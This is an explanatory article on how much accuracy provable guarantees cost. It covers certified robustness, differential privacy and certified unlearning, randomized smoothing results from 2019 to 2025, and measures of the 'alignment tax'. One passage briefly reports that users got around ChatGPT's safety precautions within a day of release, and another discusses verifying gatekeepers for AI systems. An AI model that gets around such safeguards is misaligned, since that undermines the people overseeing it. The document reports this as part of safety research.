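# The accuracy cost of provable safety guarantees, and how it has changed over time

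## What can be proved about a trained model, and why might the proof cost accuracy?

A provable guarantee for a machine-learning model is a mathematical statement about the model, or the procedure that trained it, that holds in every case within stated limits. Such guarantees exist for at least three properties. Certified robustness means that small changes to an input cannot alter the model's answer. Differential privacy means that no single training record had much influence on the model. Certified unlearning means that any influence a record still has on the model after being deleted is below a stated limit.

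Models with these guarantees have usually been less accurate than ordinary models, which are trained for the same task without a guarantee. This difference is the accuracy penalty. Whether developers adopt the guarantees depends partly on how large the penalty is and whether it shrinks as models and methods improve.

### Robustness

Take the software in a car that reads road signs from a camera. Someone who knows how the software works can often adjust the pixels of a stop sign so slightly that a person sees no difference, while the model now reads a speed limit. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. A robustness certificate rules them out in the neighbourhood of a particular image. If f is the classifier and x the image, a certificate of radius r states that

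f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r,

where the double bars stand for the size of the change.

The l2 measure of that size is ordinary straight-line distance, found by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root. The l-infinity measure is the largest change to any one value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an l2 radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by half its range, or change all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image by about 0.0013 each, which is about a third of one brightness step out of 255. An l-infinity radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps at once. A radius therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing which measure it uses.

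Two scores describe a certified classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within a radius r would alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported a certified accuracy of 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. The other 51% includes images that the model misclassified and images that it classified correctly but without a proof that covers changes of that size. Some images in the second group may still be safe from attack.

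### Differential privacy

A survey technique from 1965 contains the basic idea. A researcher wants to know how many people have shoplifted, and asks each respondent to flip a coin in secret. If it lands heads, the respondent answers truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A shoplifter then says "yes" three times in four and everyone else says it one time in four, so no single answer proves that someone has shoplifted. If a share q of respondents said "yes", the researcher's best estimate of the true share is 2q − 1/2. This estimate is noisier than one from a survey where everyone answers truthfully. If one person in ten has shoplifted, the researcher needs about nine times as many respondents to reach the same precision.

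Differential privacy extends this from a single answer to any computation on data, including the training of a model. Let A be the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. In the form given by Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

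for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results. The privacy budget ε caps the factor by which one record can raise or lower the probability of any result. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for failure, which *Differential Privacy on Finite Computers* (2017) describes as an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophic breach. In the coin-flip survey δ is zero and the factor is three, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

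The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. Suppose an attacker knows every record in a hospital's training data except one, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the missing record is a certain patient's. If we ignore δ, studying a model trained at ε = 1 can raise the attacker's confidence from 50% to at most 73%. At ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%.

Specialists disagree about how much weight this worst case deserves. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, reports general agreement that budgets below 1 give strong protection. It treats values near 10 as a workable compromise for complex models and says that its weakest tier offers little or no formal protection. Cyffers thinks that large budgets often look more alarming than they are. Suppose people report their favourite emoji out of 3,790, and the mechanism passes on the true one 75% of the time, as often as the coin-flip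 survey passes on a true answer. The budget is now 9.33, yet an observer who starts with no idea ends up only 75% sure. But an observer who had already narrowed the choice to two emoji, and then saw one of them reported, would be nearly certain.

### Unlearning

When a user tells a photo app to delete her pictures, the company can erase the files, but a face-recognition model that it trained on them still exists. Exact unlearning requires the model after deletion to have the same probability distribution as a model retrained from scratch without her pictures. The definition compares distributions because training is random, so two runs on identical data give different models. Retraining from scratch meets this standard, but each deletion request may then require as much computation as the original training run.

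Certified unlearning requires only that the deletion procedure's output be provably close in distribution to that of retraining without the deleted record. For every set of possible models, the probability that the deletion procedure produces a model in that set, and the probability that retraining does, may differ by at most a factor of e^ε plus δ, in either direction. Differential privacy uses the same inequality to compare training with a record to training without it. A model trained with differential privacy therefore already satisfies the unlearning definition for a single deleted record, without any further change. The converse does not hold, because a model can depend heavily on a record and still allow certified unlearning, as long as the developer can undo that dependence on request.

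### Proofs and empirical defences

Most protections in use today come with no proof. Engineers attack their own system with the methods they know, fix what breaks, and release it when the attacks stop working. An empirical defence of this kind may still fail against a new attack. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI tested it over several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

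The list of failed protections is longer for privacy. For years, organisations published "anonymous" data by removing names and addresses. Then Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87.1% of respondents to the 1990 US census, as Cyffers recounts. Later, more careful rules also had flaws. For example, k-anonymity makes each person in a table indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others, but applying it twice to the same data can expose individuals again. Differential privacy does not fail in this way, because its privacy budgets add up predictably over repeated use. Later processing of the output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again.

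Attacks remain useful alongside proofs because together they give a range for the true value. If the best known attack fools a classifier on 40% of images and its certified accuracy is 49%, then it is robust on between 49% and 60% of images. Similarly, a successful attack on a private model sets a lower limit on its real ε, and the proof sets an upper limit.

### Why accuracy suffers

A provable guarantee restricts a model's behaviour, and some of the behaviour it rules out helps an ordinary model make accurate predictions. A robustness certificate requires the answer to stay constant throughout a ball of radius r around an image. If a photograph of a husky and one of a wolf lie within 2r of each other, their balls touch or overlap, and no classifier can label both correctly and certify both at that radius. Even when the classes lie far apart, the model has to ignore faint patterns that predict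 the class well. Proof methods also use conservative estimates, so developers often have to make the model less sensitive to changes in its input than robustness alone would require. Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one record, usually by adding noise. This reduces accuracy most when only a few records contain a pattern. If a disease appears once in a hospital's files, for example, that record must have almost no effect on the model. Certified unlearning requires a bound on how much each record has changed the model, which developers get by restricting the type of model or by adding noise to mask whatever deletion leaves behind.

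The loss of accuracy can be very large. Cyffers puts the best ordinary accuracy on ImageNet at around 90%, against 39.2% for a model trained with full differential privacy at ε = 8. Privacy accounts for only part of this 51-point gap, because the record-holding ordinary models also differ in size and training data. Measuring the effect of privacy fairly would require more closely matched models. There may also be a theoretical minimum to the loss.

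### The safety tax

A guarantee can require extra computation, money and time as well as reduce accuracy. The total burden of making a system safer is called the safety tax or alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano used it for the gap between an AI that is as competent as possible and one that robustly tries to do what its user wants.

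LessWrong's entry on the term describes two extremes. With no tax, the safe version performs as well as the unsafe one, so there is no reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness, so the choice is between an unsafe system and none. Real cases fall somewhere between. Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. Developers can accept it, either because somebody persuades them or because they coordinate so that none loses out to a less careful rival. The tax can also be reduced, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to make safe or by making existing algorithms easier to make safe. A health regulator that insisted on differential privacy would be taking the first approach, and a researcher who found a less noisy training method would be taking the second.

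Christiano was talking about whether an AI pursues the right goals, a much broader question than whether a classifier withstands altered pixels. The tax on alignment is hard to measure because there is no agreed test of how aligned a system is. The tax on provable guarantees is easier to measure, because a certified model's accuracy penalty is the difference between two scores on the same test set.

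### What the proofs leave out

None of the three guarantees ensures safe behaviour in general, so a chatbot could have all three and still give a user dangerous advice. A robustness certificate shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong, as when a model consistently misreads a stop sign. The certificate also does not cover changes larger than r, such as fog or a tilted sign. Differential privacy at the level of single records gives much less protection to a person with many records, because the factor for ten records is e^(10ε), or about 22,000 at ε = 1. Unlearning removes the record that a user names, but not other records of the same person, such as a photo in a friend's album.

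Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs about the consequences of an AI's outputs. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Without a world model, a proof can only relate inputs to outputs, as a robustness certificate does. They admit that the specification is hard to write. "Never give harmful advice" has no agreed formal meaning, and whether advice turns out to be harmful may depend on many facts about the person who receives it.

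The main objection is that such a proof covers a model of the world, not the world itself. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that bugs in its onboard software would not cause a failure, but one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, and the verification did not cover the rest. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's co-authors, counters that a model can be inexact and still sound. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature is below 50 degrees. If that is true, a proof based on it holds.

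The reply is logically correct, but someone still has to establish that the world model is sound, and small chances of error compound. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model has a chance of at most p of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand and the plan has a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%.

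The best-funded attempt to put the idea into practice has since changed course. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out in 2024 to demonstrate frontier AI working under mathematical guarantees and to build a consensus that powerful systems should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that funding specialised ones no longer made sense. By May 2026 his successor, Ammann, judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme has moved £18 million into tools that help AI agents write formally verified software and other artefacts, starting with cybersecurity.

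## How can the cost be compared across years?

The accuracy penalty in any single year is an ordinary model's accuracy minus a guaranteed model's accuracy. A trend is harder to establish because both kinds of model improve, and two reasonable ways of comparing them can give different answers about whether the penalty is falling.

### Four measures

Let g(t) be the accuracy in year t of the best model with a particular guarantee, and o(t) the accuracy of an ordinary model. The simplest measure is the gap in percentage points:

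gap(t) = o(t) − g(t).

Research on language models often uses a gap of this kind. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. This formula doesn't include how much safety the training achieved, so a developer could lower the tax by doing less safety training. Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) instead measures the loss once the model has reached a fixed safety target. Such a target is easy to fix for provable guarantees because it is a number, such as r or ε.

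The error ratio compares how often the two models are wrong:

error ratio(t) = (1 − g(t)) / (1 − o(t)).

The lag is the time since ordinary models first reached the score that guaranteed models have now:

lag(t) = t − (first year in which an ordinary model scored at least g(t)).

The last measure is the extra computation or data that a guaranteed model needs to match an ordinary one. If an ordinary model reaches some score with an amount C of computation, and a guaranteed model needs C′ to reach the same score, then

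extra cost = C′/C − 1.

The figures in this example are invented. Ordinary models first reached 60% in year −3 and 75% in year −1.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed model | 60% | 75% |
| Ordinary model | 90% | 98% |
| Gap | 30 points | 23 points |
| Error ratio | 40/10 = 4 | 25/2 = 12.5 |
| Lag | 4 years | 6 years |

The accuracy gap shrank because the guaranteed model gained 15 points and the ordinary one only 8. But the ordinary model started at 90% and could not have gained more than 10. It eliminated four-fifths of its errors, while the guaranteed model eliminated three-eighths, so the ratio of their error rates tripled. The lag grew because guaranteed models took four years to go from 60% to 75% accuracy, while ordinary models had taken two.

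All three results are correct, and which one matters depends on how the model is used. If staff check every answer and correct mistakes, the gap measures their extra work, which has fallen from 30 corrections per hundred answers to 23. If nobody checks and each mistake causes an accident, a buyer will care more that the guaranteed model now has 12.5 times as many accidents as the unguaranteed one. The lag is useful for judging whether guaranteed models have reached a standard that people once found good enough.

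A lag also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI, a research group, measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones between January and May 2026. The average lag was four months if an open model counted as having caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better, and six months if the open model's estimated score had to be higher. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which ran to October 2025, had put the lag at three months. Changing the rule therefore shifted the result by two months, compared with an apparent increase of one month since the earlier analysis.

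The extra cost cannot be calculated from accuracy scores alone, and sometimes it has no finite value. Where images of different classes lie too close together, like the husky and the wolf, no amount of computation will raise certified accuracy to 100%. Where the measure does work, it can show how the burden changes with model size. Canale models the effort needed to reach a safety target as

B(N) = a·N^α,

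where N is the size of the model. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. Canale reanalysed public data on text classifiers from the Pythia family, which their developers had trained on adversarial examples. This is an empirical defence. The computation needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew as N^0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much.

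Canale also gives a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from small models. If the total effort is a sum of several such terms, the term with the largest exponent eventually dominates, even if it is negligible at small sizes. A curve fitted to small models then underestimates how fast the effort will grow.

### Which ordinary model?

The measured accuracy penalty of a guaranteed model depends on which ordinary model it is compared with. To isolate the effect of the guarantee, researchers train the same architecture without it. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, did this for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their network reached 91.27% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 78.82% with the best of the certified methods they tested at an l-infinity radius of 2/255. Certified training therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. However,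 the network is a standard choice in certification research, and a developer who wanted only accuracy would probably pick a different one.

For that developer, the relevant comparison is with the year's best ordinary model, which they would be giving up. But like the 51-point gap on ImageNet, this comparison can overstate the accuracy lost to the guarantee itself.

A third option is to compare against a fixed older model. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a private language model, says the model performs similarly to a non-private model from about five years earlier. This kind of comparison shows whether models with guarantees have reached a known level of usefulness, but not whether they are falling further behind current models without guarantees, because any improvement brings them closer to the fixed model.

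The choice of comparison model can reverse a trend. In the invented example, we compared the guaranteed model with the best ordinary model of each year, and the error ratio rose from 4 to 12.5. If we compare it with the 90% model of year 1 throughout, the error ratio falls from 4 to 2.5 and the gap falls from 30 points to 15. Suppose also that the guaranteed model's own architecture, without the guarantee, scores 80% in year 1 and 90% in year 5. The guarantee then accounts for 20 of the 30 points between the guaranteed model and the best ordinary model in year 1, and 15 of the 23 in year 5. The remaining points come from the best ordinary model having a better architecture or more data.

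### Leike's three taxes

All of these comparisons start from a test score, but developers also spend time and money on safety. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided the burden of aligning a model into three "taxes" in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computation and payments to people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release.

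Leike's examples come from OpenAI's work on making GPT-3 follow instructions. He guessed that developing the aligned version, InstructGPT, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3 itself. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three because it could reuse its data and code. Comparing test scores would not show this reduction in delay.

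Leike also proposed expressing the performance tax as extra computation. If the aligned model needs T% more computation when answering questions to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is T%. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one (best-of-2) has a tax of 100%. In his second example, the model needs best-of-4 on a tenth of tasks, and Leike puts the tax at 40%. Counted as in his first example, it should be 30%, since only three of the four answers are extra.

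This measure suits some guarantees better than others. A private language model can generate any number of answers without weakening its privacy guarantee, as long as the method for picking the best one does not use the private training data. In a certified image classifier, the step that picks the answer is part of the system, so the proof must cover it too. Many classifiers also give the same answer every time, so running them again does not help. For these classifiers, the extra training computation or data is a better measure.

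### Young's geometric definition

Leike's taxes can be measured only after someone has built the aligned model. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a definition that developers could in principle apply beforehand. It assumes that a language model represents concepts as directions in the high-dimensional space of its internal activity. A vector v of length 1 points towards safer behaviour. Each capability, such as arithmetic, also has a direction, along which performance improves fastest. Together the capability directions span a subspace C. The tax rate is

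τ = ‖P_C v‖²,

where P_C v is the projection of v onto C, much like the shadow that a stick casts on the floor.

If the safety direction is at right angles to every capability, τ is 0 and the developer can improve safety without affecting any of them. If it lies entirely within C, τ is 1. With a single capability at an angle of 60 degrees to safety, τ is 0.25, and the developer can make about 87% of the maximum safety improvement without changing that capability.

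Young also predicts how the tax changes with scale. Some capabilities overlap with safety only because the model has to fit many concepts into a limited number of dimensions. In a space with d dimensions, m such capabilities contribute about m/d to the tax. A hundred would add 0.1 at a thousand dimensions and 0.01 at ten thousand. Other overlaps are inherent in the task and remain at any size. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may rely on the same skills as manipulation.

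Even for the language models it was designed for, τ doesn't distinguish between cases where moving towards safety helps a capability and cases where it harms it, because squaring the projection discards its sign. If the two directions coincide, Young's equations imply that safety and capability rise together, yet τ has its maximum value of 1. Young describes a "negative tax" for cases where capability gains support safety, but τ alone does not identify them.

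The definition does not fit provable guarantees. A robustness certificate covers the worst input in a ball, whereas Young averages the model's internal changes over many inputs. Young acknowledges that the theory does not cover adversarial robustness and expects the tax there to be higher. The mismatch is more basic for differential privacy, because the guarantee belongs to the training procedure rather than the model. A private procedure and an ordinary one could by chance produce identical models, with all the same internal angles, but only the private one's model would come with a guarantee. Certified unlearning has the same problem, since its guarantee also concerns the probabilities of producing different models.

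As in the theory, the accuracy penalty of a guarantee can include a part that the task makes unavoidable and a part that better methods or larger models could remove.

### How a false trend can appear

The most obvious reason for the measured cost to change between years is a change in the guarantee. If one private model scores 60% at ε = 2 and a later one scores 75% at ε = 8, the weaker guarantee may explain the whole improvement. Better privacy accounting can also lower the reported ε by giving a tighter limit for the same training run. Two values of ε can't be compared if the definition of a record has changed, for example from a whole document to a short passage.

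Robustness results are also hard to compare across years because a method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. When Mao and colleagues retuned an older method, CROWN-IBP, on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy rose from 53.97% to 57.11%, while its clean accuracy fell from 71.52% to 67.60%. A graph of only one score would show either a clear improvement or a clear decline, depending on the score. It is fairer to compare Pareto fronts, which contain the results where neither score can improve without the other getting worse.

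Extra data can also give a false impression of progress. If a model with a guarantee is pretrained on public data and the ordinary model it is compared with is not, the accuracy gap may shrink even though the guarantee reduces accuracy as much as before. In a matched comparison, both models get the same extra data.

Tuning can distort results in a similar way. Researchers who try hundreds of settings and keep the one that scores best on the test images are partly selecting for luck. This seems to be common in certified training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) tuned on separate images instead and got consistently worse results. If later teams try more settings, their scores may rise for this reason alone.

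Poorly tuned baselines also make progress look larger than it is. In published results for handwritten digits at an l-infinity radius of 0.3, a method from 2024 had 0.52 percentage points more certified accuracy than one from 2021. When Mao and colleagues tuned both methods carefully, the gap shrank to 0.10 points.

Small test samples make differences of this size hard to trust. The standard error of an accuracy score s on n randomly chosen images is

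√(s(1 − s)/n).

Certification by adding random noise can require 100,000 noisy copies of each image, so researchers often test only a few hundred images. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses 500 ImageNet images, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses 250. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points with 500 images and 6.2 with 250. If two papers use different random sets of 500 images, their scores have to differ by about 6 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Testing both methods on the same images usually reduces this sampling error.

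A benchmark can also become too easy for ordinary models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level that seems achievable. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they studied were saturated. Once ordinary models have saturated a test, any improvement in models with safety guarantees narrows the gap on that test, even if the gap is widening on harder problems.

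The error ratio has its own problem near 100% accuracy, because some of the remaining errors are due to wrong labels in the test set. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) found wrong or disputed labels on at least 0.54% of CIFAR-10 test images and 5.83% of ImageNet validation images. Suppose that 1% of the labels in the invented example are wrong and that both models classify those images correctly. In year 5 the true error rates are then 1% and 24%, so the ratio is 24 rather than 12.5. The bias can also go the other way. The same paper found that larger models were more likely to reproduce the wrong labels, so that their incorrect answers were counted as correct.

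Exposure to test questions can distort the measured lag between models. *How far behind are open models?* uses results on 17 benchmarks to put open models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private tests. Public questions can end up in training data, and developers can tune their models towards them. With differential privacy, a public test may instead make the lag look larger than it is, because an ordinary model can memorise a test question that appears in its training data, while a differentially private model is much less able to do so.

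## What does robustness cost when it is certified by adding random noise?

Randomized smoothing turns an image classifier into one whose predictions have certified l2 robustness. The proof treats the classifier as a black box, so it applies to networks of any size or design. This allowed Cohen and colleagues to certify predictions on full-size ImageNet photographs in 2019, when no other certified defence worked at that scale.

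### How noise becomes a proof

To classify the earlier picture of a stop sign, the software makes many copies of it and adds Gaussian noise to each, changing every pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. An ordinary network, the base classifier, labels each noisy copy. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, sets its strength.

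An attacker who alters the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case exactly. Suppose the top label wins a share p of all possible noisy copies. After a shift of length s, its share is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ),

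where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The label keeps its majority as long as this share exceeds one half, which gives the certified radius:

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

A more general version, r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), also uses an upper limit q on the runner-up's share. Setting q to 1 − p gives the shorter formula.

Nobody can label every possible noisy copy, so the software estimates p from a sample:

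1. It labels 100 noisy copies and takes the most common label as its candidate.
2. It labels 100,000 fresh copies and counts the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, it calculates a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, it puts the bound into the formula and reports the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that 90,300 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "stop sign". The lower bound on p is then about 0.90. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, the certified radius is about 0.64. An attack of size 0.3 could reduce the "stop sign" share from 90% to 75% at worst, and only an attack of at least 0.64 could change the prediction. With a lower bound of 0.99, the radius would be about 1.16.

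Because of the sampling, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The certified radius can also be much smaller than the true one. The formula gives the radius for the least robust base classifier that could have produced the votes, and Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius. They also constructed a smoothed classifier that no attack can fool but whose certified radius is close to zero.

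### Why a larger radius costs accuracy

For a given share of the vote, doubling the noise doubles the radius. A bound of 99% at σ = 0.25 proves a radius of 0.58, and at σ = 0.5 a bound of 88% is enough for the same radius. But noise also hides the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, so the base classifier makes more mistakes and wins fewer votes. The results of Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, all in per cent, show both effects:

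| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified, r = 0.25 | Certified, r = 0.5 | Certified, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 22 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 22 |

The zeros come from the sampling. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25 the limit is 0.95, so no image can have a certificate of radius 1. Taking more samples raises the limit very slowly, since it is already about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies. A developer who wants a large radius has to add more noise and accept the lower clean accuracy.

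High-resolution images tolerate more noise. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so a classifier for the larger image can withstand twice as much noise as one for the smaller, averaged image. Cohen and colleagues proved that it can also have twice the certified radius. A given radius is therefore a weaker requirement for larger images, which helps explain why certified accuracy at r = 1 is often higher on ImageNet (224-by-224 pixels) than on CIFAR-10 (32-by-32), even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many categories.

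### From noisy training to denoising

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy images so that it would learn to recognise them. Four months later, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added training against attacks. For each training image, they searched for the small change that most reduced the smoothed classifier's confidence in the right label, estimating that confidence by averaging over up to eight noisy copies. They then trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the altered image. The certificate still comes from counting votes, not from the training itself, but the right label now wins by a larger margin. On ImageNet at r = 1, certified accuracy rose from 37% to 45%, while clean accuracy fell from 57% to 55%.

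Both methods need a specially trained classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead left an existing classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it, a network that estimates the clean image from a noisy one. Without a denoiser, smoothing a standard ImageNet classifier gave a certified accuracy of 4% at r = 0.5, because the classifier had not been trained on such noise. The denoiser raised this to 33%, still well below the 49% that Cohen and colleagues had reached. But the method also worked on commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and others, whose networks the researchers could not inspect, and a better denoiser could improve the certificates.

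Diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it in stages, already provided a much better denoiser. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) took a publicly available diffusion model and found the stage at which its noise matched σ. They ran a single denoising step from there and passed the result to an off-the-shelf classifier. Running all the remaining stages produced sharper pictures, but the classifier did worse on them because the diffusion model had added details that were not in the original. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at r = 0.5 reached 71.1%, against a previous best of 57%, but at r = 3 it was 13.1%, about ten points below the best earlier method. The researchers suspect that under very heavy noise even a single step can add features of the wrong object.

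Denoised images still differ from the clean ones the classifier was trained on. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues reduced this problem by training the classifier a little further on denoised images (fine-tuning). Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, used harder images for the fine-tuning. They started from random noise, adjusted it in the direction that most increased the classifier's error after denoising, and trained the classifier on the resulting image.

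The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with the same model's clean accuracy in brackets.

| | CIFAR-10, r = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, r = 1 | ImageNet, r = 0.5 | ImageNet, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 61 (77) | 22 (66) | 49 (67) | 37 (57) |
| Salman and colleagues, 2019 | 73 (about 85) | 38 (57) | 56 (65) | 45 (55) |
| Salman and colleagues, 2020 | 56 (72) | 19 (44) | 33 (60) | 14 (38) |
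| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 79.3 (91.2) | 35.5 (81.5) | 71.1 (82.8) | 54.3 (77.1) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 69.6 (75.2) | 46.6 (75.2) | 74 (79) | 64 (79) |

On CIFAR-10 at r = 1, certified accuracy more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, and clean accuracy rose by about nine points. But 16 of the 25 points gained in certified accuracy came within four months in 2019.

Progress is less clear at r = 0.25, where the adversarially trained classifier of 2019 still beats the 2025 one, by 73% to 69.6%. Hedayatnia and colleagues list the older method at 74.9% with extra training data, but it leads even without that data. Salman and colleagues reached 81% in 2019 with ImageNet pretraining and additional unlabelled images, more than any entry in that column. The older results are higher partly because Salman and colleagues also tried σ = 0.12, which suits small radii, whereas the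 2022 and 2025 methods were tested only at 0.25 and above. The newer methods might do better with less noise.

The 2025 ImageNet results should be read more cautiously because they come from only 100 images. The 64% score has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way. Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 images, so their 54.3% has a margin of about 3 points. The two scores differ by 9.7 points, which is just within the margin of about 10 points for that difference, so it could be due to chance.

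Hedayatnia and colleagues also reran the 2022 method with a classifier of 87 million parameters instead of the original 305 million. At r = 1 it scored 54% unmodified and 59% after fine-tuning on images with ordinary random noise. Choosing the noise adversarially therefore accounts for five of the ten points gained, or five images. If both versions were tested on the same 100 images and the new one did better on all five where their results differed, a result that one-sided would occur by chance one time in 16. The new version also scored higher at all six radii tested, which is some further evidence, though results for the same images at different radii are not independent.

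### Better smoothing or stronger components?

Some of these gains may come from larger networks and more data, which would have helped an ordinary model too. Carlini and colleagues ran an experiment on CIFAR-10 that helps to separate the causes. They used the same diffusion model, trained only on CIFAR-10, with two classifiers, and fine-tuned both on denoised images. One classifier was trained only on CIFAR-10 and scored 95.2% as an ordinary model. The other was larger, had been pretrained on a much bigger collection of photographs, and scored 97.9% as an ordinary model.

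At σ = 0.25, smoothing lowered the weaker classifier's clean accuracy by 9.3 points to 85.9%, and the stronger one's by 6.7 points to 91.2%. Certified accuracy at r = 0.25 was 76.7% for the weaker classifier and 79.3% for the stronger one, which was 18.5 and 18.6 points below their ordinary accuracy. At r = 1, the stronger classifier certified slightly fewer images than the weaker one, 35.5% against 36.4%. Pretraining improved the smoothed model's accuracy on unaltered images but did not narrow the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy.

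The way the denoiser was trained mattered more. Carlini and colleagues trained one denoiser only on noise of σ = 0.5 and another on the full range of noise that diffusion models are normally trained on. At σ = 0.5, a classifier recognised 60.1% of the images cleaned by the first denoiser and 72.3% of those cleaned by the second. Both denoisers used the same CIFAR-10 photographs for training, so extra data cannot explain the 12-point gain.

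The 2025 results on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. Hedayatnia and colleagues put the CIFAR-10 diffusion model in front of a 110-layer network of the kind Cohen and colleagues used in 2019. The rise from 22% to 46.6% at r = 1 therefore did not come from extra photographs, though some of it came from size, since the diffusion model adds about 50 million parameters.

On ImageNet, the causes are harder to separate because the denoiser, the classifier and the pretraining data all changed between 2019 and 2022. The best available comparison is between the original 2022 system and the 2025 rerun with a smaller classifier, both at σ = 0.5 and without fine-tuning. The larger classifier scored 77.1% against 73% on clean images, 67.8% against 62% at r = 0.5, and 54.3% against 54% at r = 1. The rerun used 100 images, so none of these differences is reliable by itself. But the pattern matches CIFAR-10,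 where a stronger classifier helped on clean images and at small radii but not at large ones.

The accuracy loss remains substantial even with strong components. The larger ImageNet classifier scores 88.6% as an ordinary model and 82.8% on clean images when smoothed at σ = 0.25, about 6 points lower. Certified accuracy is about 17 points below the ordinary score at r = 0.5 and about 34 points below it at r = 1.

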